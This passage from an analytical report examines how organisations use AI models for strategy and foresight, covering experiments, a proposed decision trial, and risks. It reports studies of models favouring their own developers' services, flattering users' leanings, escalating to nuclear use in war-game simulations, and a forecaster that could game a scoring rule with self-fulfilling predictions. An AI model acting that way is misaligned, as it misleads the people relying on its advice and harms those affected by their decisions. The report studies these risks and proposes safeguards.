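| 113 with a PhD | Ordinary chatbot | +4.7* | +0.55 |
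| 113 with a PhD | Aristotle | +8.4* | +0.16 |
| 184 with at least ten years in management | Ordinary chatbot | +0.8 | +0.20 |
| 184 with at least ten years in management | Aristotle | +4.0 | +0.42* |

On average, Aristotle made managers more optimistic about their plans without improving the plans. Experienced managers' plans did improve. Their confidence also rose significantly, by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, although Camuffo and colleagues conclude that this group improved without inflated confidence. The rise may have been justified, since the plans were better. The improvement in plans is uncertain (p = 0.046) because the researchers compared two tools on eight measures in several groups, and a few such results would appear by chance.

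Camuffo and colleagues also sorted 1,273 of the managers' messages by purpose. In some, managers delegated the whole task to the tool, while in others they asked it to judge or improve their own work. Delegation fell from 32% of first messages to 19% of third messages, which the researchers interpret as a shift towards working with the tool. But part of the drop arose because managers who sent only one message delegated more often than the rest, which raised the share of delegation among first messages but not third ones.

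Among managers with a PhD, 64% of those using Aristotle sent a single message, compared with 34% of those using the ordinary chatbot. Experienced managers used Aristotle more to check and refine their plans. Csaszar and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a tool's design determines whether people evaluate its output or delegate passively. The messages suggest that the user matters just as much. The experiment randomized which tool managers received but not their education or experience, so something else about these groups could explain the difference in how they used the tools.

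The design seems to have had some effect. Managers' self-reported tendency to over-rely on AI rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale with the ordinary chatbot and by 0.18 points with Aristotle. A tool could go further by making managers answer an objection before it drafts anything, but this experiment did not test that.

Nobody built any of the startups, so the experts' ratings don't show how well the plans would have worked. The team's next registered trial has the same limitation. *A Design Centric View of AI Enhanced Decision Making* (Camuffo, 2025) lists the trial's outcomes as participants' confidence, their estimates of success, and the quality and novelty of their theories.

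### Two foresight cycles at Siemens

In a study published in *Futures* in July 2026, René Rohrbeck, Stephan Szuppa and Julia Schmidt compared two cycles of Trend Radar, a foresight process that Siemens's training arm, Siemens Professional Education, uses to decide which trends to act on. People did all the work in the 2023 cycle, and AI did some of it in the 2025 cycle. The researchers used documents, records of staff effort, interviews and two focus groups.

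| Measure | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reports analysed | 3 | 16 |
| Trends on the long list | 73 | 87 |
| Time to draft one trend profile | About 3.5 hours | About 1.25 hours |
| Initiatives given priority | 4 | 8 |

The process has five phases. In the first, Scope, staff set the boundaries of the exercise without AI, and they rated AI's value in that phase at 1.9 out of 5. They also chose every source themselves before a model read anything. A trend needed two independent sources to reach the long list.

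The largest changes came in the next two phases, Scan and Analyse, where routine work fell by about half. The models summarised reports, removed duplicates, drafted text and proposed links between trends. Staff rated them at 4.2 for Scan and 3.7 for Analyse. The models also suggested initiatives during Scan, whereas in 2023 staff had developed these only after interviewing experts. In 2025 staff asked 57 experts to challenge the early suggestions. Staff still decided what the trends meant for the company in the last two phases, Assess and Act, where they rated AI at 3.8 and 3.4.

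The whole cycle took as long as before, because it follows Siemens's annual planning calendar. Spending on outside advice and software rose moderately. Staff found that experts would not accept AI-generated material until they had debated it, which limits how much time faster drafting can save.

Reading five times as many reports added only about a fifth more trends. The extra reading may still be worthwhile if one of the added trends proves important, but participants said the longer list made it harder to set priorities because everything began to look relevant. The number of initiatives doubled from four to eight, perhaps because the staff found more good ideas, or perhaps because they were less able to reject weak ones. The study does not show whether the eight initiatives led to better results than the four.

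A single case also can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in two years. The staff had more practice, and there were different trends to find. Szuppa works for the unit, which helps explain the unusually detailed records but also means that he was assessing his own organisation. The process did not link each AI-written statement to its source passage, so reviewers could not easily check the larger volume of material.

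### How practitioners and governments use models

Siemens was more systematic than most. The World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports the survey, mentioned earlier, of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries. About two-thirds used AI in their foresight work. Of those users, 69% analysed or grouped trends with it, 63% developed scenarios (roughly 42% of everyone surveyed), and 60% scanned for early signs of change.

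Most used it to gather and summarise material, which sped up their work by about 10% to 15%. A smaller group used it to suggest ideas and test their own. Very few had built it into the whole process with tools made for the purpose.

Among the experts who had used AI for foresight, 43% called it highly useful or essential, compared with 16% of those who had not. The Forum and the OECD take this as a sign that experience makes people value the tools more. An equally possible explanation is that people who find AI useless stop using it. The experts also came from three professional networks, whose members may be keener on new methods than the average planner.

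Only 53% of public-sector respondents said they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 93% in the private sector. Public-sector respondents also described obstacles, including resistance from leaders and confidentiality rules that keep sensitive documents out of AI tools. Across all sectors, 27% of users worked for an organisation with formal ethical guidelines for using AI in foresight.

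The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* gives the steps of its "fast-food foresight" exercise. Two OECD staff members each had a strategy meeting coming up, one about communications and the other about a research programme with a partner facing political change. They spent about half the available time writing down the purpose of the exercise, the organisations they dealt with, and outside factors such as elections. They then gave a chatbot seven prompts, correcting its answers as they went:

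1. Study this description of our organisation, its partners and the wider world.
2. List our most important objectives.
3. List changes among our partners that could disrupt those objectives.
4. List the most surprising and important changes in the wider world that could do so.
5. Combine these into four contrasting scenarios.
6. Write two questions that each scenario raises for our strategy now.
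7. Put the scenarios, opportunities, threats and questions in a table.

The third and fourth prompts also have the model propose what might change, although the staff members say that people did the thinking. Proposing these changes normally takes weeks of research and workshops. People add their own early signs of change only if they have them.

The first prompt works best with a frank account of an organisation's plans and partners, but many governments would not let officials enter one into a public chatbot. The staff advise readers to follow their own confidentiality rules, check for bias and disclose the use of AI. They consider the results good enough for informal discussion among colleagues but not for official publications without a thorough review. They did not measure whether either meeting went better.

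### Faster work and better decisions

Practitioners mention speed more than any other benefit. In the survey, 39% of the benefits that AI users reported concerned saving time, and 7% concerned better quality or scope. The survey puts the saving at 10% to 15%, while *Outsmarting uncertainty*, from the Australian university QUT, gives a 60% cut in costs in its title. At Siemens, drafting a profile took 64% less time, but the full cycle took just as long as before. A planning department that hopes to save money therefore needs to check which part of the work a figure covers.

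It is much less clear whether faster work leads to better decisions. UNSW BusinessThink describes research based on seven runs of an executive course and more than a dozen consulting sessions. In one case, a manufacturer used AI to write a vivid scenario of a year-long blockade, and its executives then invested in local suppliers. The scenario seems to have changed a decision, as Shell's planners had hoped theirs would. But the executives might have invested anyway, and it is unclear whether the money was well spent.

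This gap could affect which tasks organisations give to AI. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to the journal issue that both experiments were written for, argues that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Hours saved are easy to measure, and managers who judge foresight tools mainly by time saved may automate the parts of the work that are quickest to check, whether or not those parts improve their decisions.

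### A trial that measures decisions

None of the studies above followed a large number of real decisions to their results. A trial that did so would need decisions that many organisations make regularly and whose results become clear within one to three years. Researchers should also be able to work out afterwards what the alternatives would have cost. Decisions about how many spare parts to stock would be suitable, because a company that knows its actual deliveries and production can calculate what each level of stock would have cost.

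The result of a single decision is a misleading guide to whether the decision was good. Suppose a factory can spend €1 million a year on extra stock that would prevent a €20 million loss if deliveries stopped, and the chance of that happening is 10% each year. Holding the stock saves an average of €1 million a year (0.1 × €20 million − €1 million). But in nine years out of ten deliveries continue, and holding the stock looks like a waste of money even though it was the better decision.

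The trial must therefore cover many decisions. Suppose that 50% of decisions made without a model turn out better than the main alternative, and that using a model would raise this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 385 independent decisions in each group. If each company contributes ten decisions, and those decisions are correlated at 0.1 because the same people make them, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 731 decisions, or 74 companies, in each group.

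The trial would randomly assign companies to work with or without a model. Those without one should get the same deadline and budget, with the money for the tool spent on extra hours of human analysis. Otherwise the trial would only show that more help is better than less. A third group could use a tool that makes managers defend their assumptions, to test whether Aristotle really benefited experienced managers.

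Every team would record its preferred option before getting any help. It would then record its final choice, the money committed, its main assumptions and how likely it thought each assumption was to fail. These records would show whether the model changed the decision. Researchers would also check whether the company carried out the decision, since most of Shell's decision centres failed to act on the 1972 scenarios.

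Researchers would rewrite each decision in a standard form, so that a model's polished prose could not be recognised or rewarded. Independent experts would then rate the decisions soon after they were made, and researchers would compare the ratings with the outcomes once those were known. If the ratings predicted which decisions went well, later trials could rely on them without waiting years. If they did not, experiments that depend on such ratings, including Camuffo and colleagues', would provide much weaker evidence.

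The main measure would be how much more each choice cost than the best alternative, averaged over all decisions. Companies should start in different years and come from different industries, because otherwise a single event, such as a blocked shipping route, could decide the result for most of them. Having users make the last decision without the model would show whether they had lost any skill.

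GPT-4o, which both experiments used, is already far behind the best current systems. Companies should therefore switch to newer models as they appear during the trial, so that the result applies to the way of working rather than only to an obsolete model. Three years would still be too short to test decisions such as building a refinery. For those, researchers could keep the teams' records and continue checking each year which assumptions had failed.

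## Risks of leaving strategy to models

Few companies will wait three years for the results of such a trial before deciding how much of their strategy to leave to a model, and many will be tempted to leave a lot of it.

### The case for deferring

Planners can get forecasts from models quickly and cheaply. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

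Leaders also take a risk if they refuse to use AI for analysis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that they will rely on narrower evidence in a field where mistakes are catastrophic.

Human review can also make a good forecast worse. NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* calls this risk an "augmentation trap". In the Kickstarter tournament, Csaszar and colleagues found that combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's was less accurate than using the model's ranking alone.

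Averaging a model's forecast with a manager's can be less accurate than using the model's alone. Suppose the model's probabilities are typically off by 10 percentage points and the manager's by 20, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging the two gives a mean squared error of (0.1² + 0.2²)/4 = 0.0125, which is worse than the model's own 0.01. If the manager's view gets only a fifth of the weight, the error falls to 0.8² × 0.1² + 0.2² × 0.2² = 0.008. The manager does know something useful, but equal weighting gives that view too much influence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 or more, the manager's view should get no weight.

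To choose these weights, an organisation needs a record of both sides' errors. It can build one for forecasts of next quarter's sales within a year or two, but nobody has one for ten-year questions.

A model that flatters its user can still improve some of that user's decisions, although flattery is a common objection to taking a model's advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as forecasting the stock market or dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. The chatbot moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, though 82% of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result had expected it to push them further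 apart. Accuracy also rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Apparently the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. However, the tasks were short, and the participants had no careers or budgets to defend.

### Trust carried from short questions to long ones

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes how people transfer trust from something familiar to something new, and do so more readily when the tasks are similar. A ten-year question looks much like a ten-week one to a manager, who types both into the same box and gets back the same kind of percentage and source list. But accuracy may not carry over from short-range forecasts to long-range ones. In the measles forecasts, the more capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse twenty weeks ahead. The close agreement about colds in 2040 is also weak evidence of accuracy, since none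 of the three forecasters has a track record with 14-year forecasts.

A model's good record can make people careless. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Their own experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets changed theirs about 40% less often than the public. They switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told testing was still under way. This information made little difference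 to the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference. But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, so they also had better reason to stick to their first answers. Planners also can't check a scenario for 2036 against visible features, as someone identifying an aircraft can check its wing shape.

People can also trust models too little. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. A company might therefore rely on a model for ten-year forecasts without evidence that it can make them, then abandon it after one bad miss, even for the short-range questions it answers well. Keeping a separate record of the model's accuracy for each subject and time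 horizon would guard against both mistakes. The record for ten-year forecasts would stay empty for a long time, and managers should be shown that it is empty.

### When many organisations make the same mistake

Suppose 20 manufacturers each have a 10% chance of failing to foresee a parts shortage. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more miss it is about seven in a million. If they all adopt the same model, which fails 8% of the time, each company is less likely to run short, but there is an 8% chance that all 20 run short at once, with no competitor or supplier holding spare stock.

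A company that kept its own forecasters could do very well in that year, which gives some companies a reason to keep theirs. But they would have to accept slightly worse forecasts in all the other years and explain this to their shareholders.

Nobody seems to have measured how often organisations that use similar models make the same mistakes, so the evidence is indirect. Models from different developers tend to give the same answers, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to a chatbot made people's choices more alike. Asking the same model again does not remove its bias. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. However, companies give models different private information and ask different questions, so their plans may differ more than these results suggest.

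### Forecasts that change what they predict

A widely used model can also change the events it forecasts, even if nobody intends it to. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that make them.

Take a company that has to borrow money for a year. Its lenders want to earn 3% on average and would recover 40% of the sum they are owed at the start if it defaulted. If they believe that the chance of default is p, they charge the interest rate r that satisfies

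(1 − p)(1 + r) + 0.4p = 1.03.

Suppose the company has a 2% chance of defaulting when it pays 4.3% interest, and each additional percentage point of interest raises that chance by 1.4 percentage points. A forecaster publishes an estimate, and the lenders believe it.

| Published chance of default | Interest the lenders charge | Actual chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3% | 2% |
| 6% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
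| 10% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 22% |

Forecasts of 2% and 10% for the same company in the same condition both turn out to be exactly right, because publishing a forecast changes the company's chance of default. Among 100 such companies, publishing 10% instead of 2% would cause about eight extra defaults, and the forecaster would still appear well calibrated in a later check.

This also undermines the guarantee that proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts. The expected Brier score, (q − p)² + p(1 − p), does so only if the forecast q can't affect the probability p. In this example, the first term is zero for both forecasts, but the second is 0.0196 at 2% and 0.09 at 10%. A model trained to minimize this score would do better to publish 2%, which is also good for the company. But it would do better still by publishing 99% if that made every lender refuse credit and the company then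 failed. Training on past events, rather than on live forecasts that people act on, avoids this problem.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, for instance if the bank gives the company more time because of a warning. A conditional forecast would be safer in either case. The forecaster could publish the chance of default at several interest rates, so lenders could see how much of the risk came from their own terms.

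The numbers in this example are invented. The effect will be small if few lenders read the forecaster's predictions. Sarma and colleagues include this problem among the limitations of current methods for forecasting AI.

### Goals presented as predictions

Two people can accept the same forecast and reasonably make different decisions. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who differ in how they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation. A decision also depends on what people want, which options they have and how much risk they will accept. A model that recommends a plan has to make assumptions about all of these, and readers may mistake its recommendation for a prediction.

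A model can influence a decision without recommending anything. Suppose a ministry asks a model for four scenarios to help it decide the future of an old power station, and demand for electricity rises in all four. The ministry will probably discuss how to extend the station's life and never consider closing it. Each scenario may be plausible, and an accuracy check would not reveal that the model left out futures in which demand stays flat or falls.

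Developers' interests could enter the advice this way, and models sometimes favour the companies that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some models play down their own makers' controversies more than other companies'. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the question mentioned Anthropic, its developer, than when it mentioned other companies. GPT-5.5's answers did not depend on whether the question named OpenAI, and Google's Gemini gave a lower probability when the question mentioned Google.

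A model's bias toward its provider's services can be much larger when the model acts for the user. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tested models on writing software. Gemini 2.5 Flash's excess preference for Google's services was 19 percentage points when it answered directly and 39 when it worked as an agent. GPT-5.4's excess preference for its provider's services was 0.5 points when it answered directly and 7 as an agent. A company that asks a model for a ten-year technology strategy should therefore check who sells what the model recommends. None of these tests shows that a developer deliberately biased strategic advice.

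Users can bias the advice too. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot favoured whatever its user already leaned towards. Outsiders can bias it through the text that models learn from. League and Dawson cite research in *Nature* which found that models prompted in the language of a country where the state tightly controls the press give answers friendlier to that country's government. A planner assessing China's intentions might therefore get different answers by asking in Chinese.

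### Persuasion through advice

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Models are already better than skilled people at persuasion in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models and people tried to change strangers' views on British policies. The models shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

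The models seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. The models' advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom received a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have such a conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the persuasion seen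 in studies has not appeared in the real world.

This is less reassuring for strategy. Planners start these conversations themselves, as Unum's team did when it had a model argue for and against the company's assumptions. The covert chatbot also could only act when its subject came up, whereas a model that drafts a company's scenarios works on the same decision for weeks. Neither experiment tested managers, so it is unclear how far the results apply to them.

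Managers can't rely on their impression of an adviser to protect them from bad advice. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories, and people rated the models that promoted the theories as more informative than those that debunked them. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories. But people don't always follow advisers they rate highly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people who discussed a donation with an adviser judged AI advisers more rational and trustworthy than human ones, yet gave no differently from people who had received no advice.

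Studies have found different results on whether warning people about AI persuasion reduces its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its exact instructions reduced its influence on all 60 policy issues tested, while a plain label did little. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. The first warning gave people more information, which may explain the difference, though the topics also differed. A planning team could easily follow the first approach by printing the prompt above every scenario.

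### Lost skill and unclear responsibility

La Malfa and colleagues collected scenarios of workplace risk, nearly all written by a language model that was told to consider how people interact with agents. Of these scenarios, 21.3% concern people losing skills or the ability to oversee the work. Most of that group involve an agent that assists a worker rather than replacing one, so keeping a person involved may not preserve the skill. Because the scenarios are generated, the percentage doesn't measure how often workers lose skills, and nobody seems to have measured the loss among strategic planners.

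Harford compares asking a model for a finished forecast to having it write one's essay, which may be excellent but teaches the person nothing. Scenario planning is useful partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through a problem together. Harford adds that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, a benefit people don't get from only reading the forecasts.

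Strategy is harder to hand over than the many skills people willingly gave up once machines became reliable enough, because a strategic failure can stay hidden for years. People may still give up some parts of planning, but if junior planners never build a scenario themselves, the company may eventually have nobody who can tell that the model's scenarios are poor.

When a model drafts a plan, an analyst edits it and a committee approves it, each person can assume that somebody else was responsible for checking the premises. Sarma and colleagues' RAND study shows one way to address this. Three language models did most of the drafting, but human researchers directed, fact-checked and revised the text, put their names to it, and disclosed this process to readers. A company could likewise name one person who must be able to defend each assumption without consulting the model.

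### Models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied models' strategic choices most closely in military and diplomatic crises. Payne, who ran one of these studies, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but that models already advise human strategists.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, each side forecast the other's move, then both chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

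The models also extrapolated too far from past behavior. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In two of the games with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's history of restraint just before GPT-5.2 escalated sharply.

These results are weak evidence of how a model would advise a real leader, because the models played leaders rather than advising them, one side's profile described its leaders as highly tolerant of risk, and Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison.

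The objectives set in a war game may matter more than which models play it. League and Dawson set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and the models found ways to avoid war, even when one side received extra weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they don't know which difference from Payne's games mattered. Prompt writers have reason to be careful, since a single sentence about the goal may change the advice completely.

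*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models recommended what a named country should do in each, choosing from a fixed list of actions. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every version five times and shuffled the options, collecting about 380,000 answers.

On questions about how far to escalate, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. The average was 31% for models advising North Korea and 10% for models advising the United States, although some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not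 in others, which a staff that asked only once would not see.

The fixed list also left out some advice the models preferred. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time proposed conditional cooperation instead. The study didn't compare the models' answers with experts', so it can't show whether the models' advice was too aggressive.

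In an older experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared 107 national security experts with models in an invented crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model's speed can be a weakness in a crisis, when leaders may need to slow things down and let tempers cool.

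AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is probably right that no political leader would override their own judgment about using nuclear weapons to follow an AI's advice, but the advice may already have shaped that judgment. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but a model could still influence the assessments and options those humans receive.

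### Safeguards

Organisations can reduce these risks without giving up models altogether. Researchers have tested parts of the main safeguards, but not whether those safeguards improve long-range decisions.

| Safeguard | Main risks it addresses | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| People forecast before they see the model's answer | Misplaced trust, lost skill | Used in several experiments, but not compared with seeing the model's answer first |
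| Several unlike models | Shared error, one developer's bias | Combining models improves short-range forecasts, up to a point |
| Recorded assumptions with warning signs | Misplaced trust, unclear responsibility | Proposed, with no trial of its effect on decisions |
| Limits on what a model may decide | Lost skill, unclear responsibility | Proposed or promised, with no trial |

Making a forecast before seeing the model's advice gives people practice and shows later whether the model changed their minds. It also gives an organisation the record of errors it needs to decide how much weight to give its people and the model. The cadets, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants and the managers who used Aristotle all gave their own judgements before receiving advice. But so did everyone they were compared with, so these experiments can't show whether doing so helped. A simple trial could test this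 by randomly choosing who forecasts first.

Using several models helps only as far as their errors differ. If two models are each wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability

p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two models each have a probability p = 0.1 of being wrong, both will be wrong 1% of the time if their errors are independent and 6.4% of the time if their errors have a correlation of r = 0.6. In the second case, a planner who takes agreement between the models as confirmation will be misled more than six times as often.

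Models from different companies may still make the same errors. In Jensen and colleagues' test, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their advice on escalation. But no pair differed significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, and nearly every answer advised against it. An organisation therefore has to compare models on the kind of question it plans to ask. Even then, different answers are only weak evidence that the models' errors are independent.

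As in assumption-based planning, each recorded assumption needs a warning sign and a response, and someone has to watch for the sign. Sarma and colleagues advise matching the sign to the decision. For example, security measures should respond to what new AI systems can do, while workforce plans can wait for observed changes in jobs. A model could watch for the signs, but people should choose them, because a model may overlook an assumption built into its own reasoning.

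Limits on delegation could depend on how soon an organisation would discover a mistake and how cheaply it could reverse it. A model might be allowed to reorder spare parts by itself, because the company will see the results within months and can change the next order. The model should not decide alone whether to build a refinery. The limits also have to cover the steps before a decision, because a board that formally makes the final decision has still delegated much of it if a model wrote the question, the scenarios and all the options.
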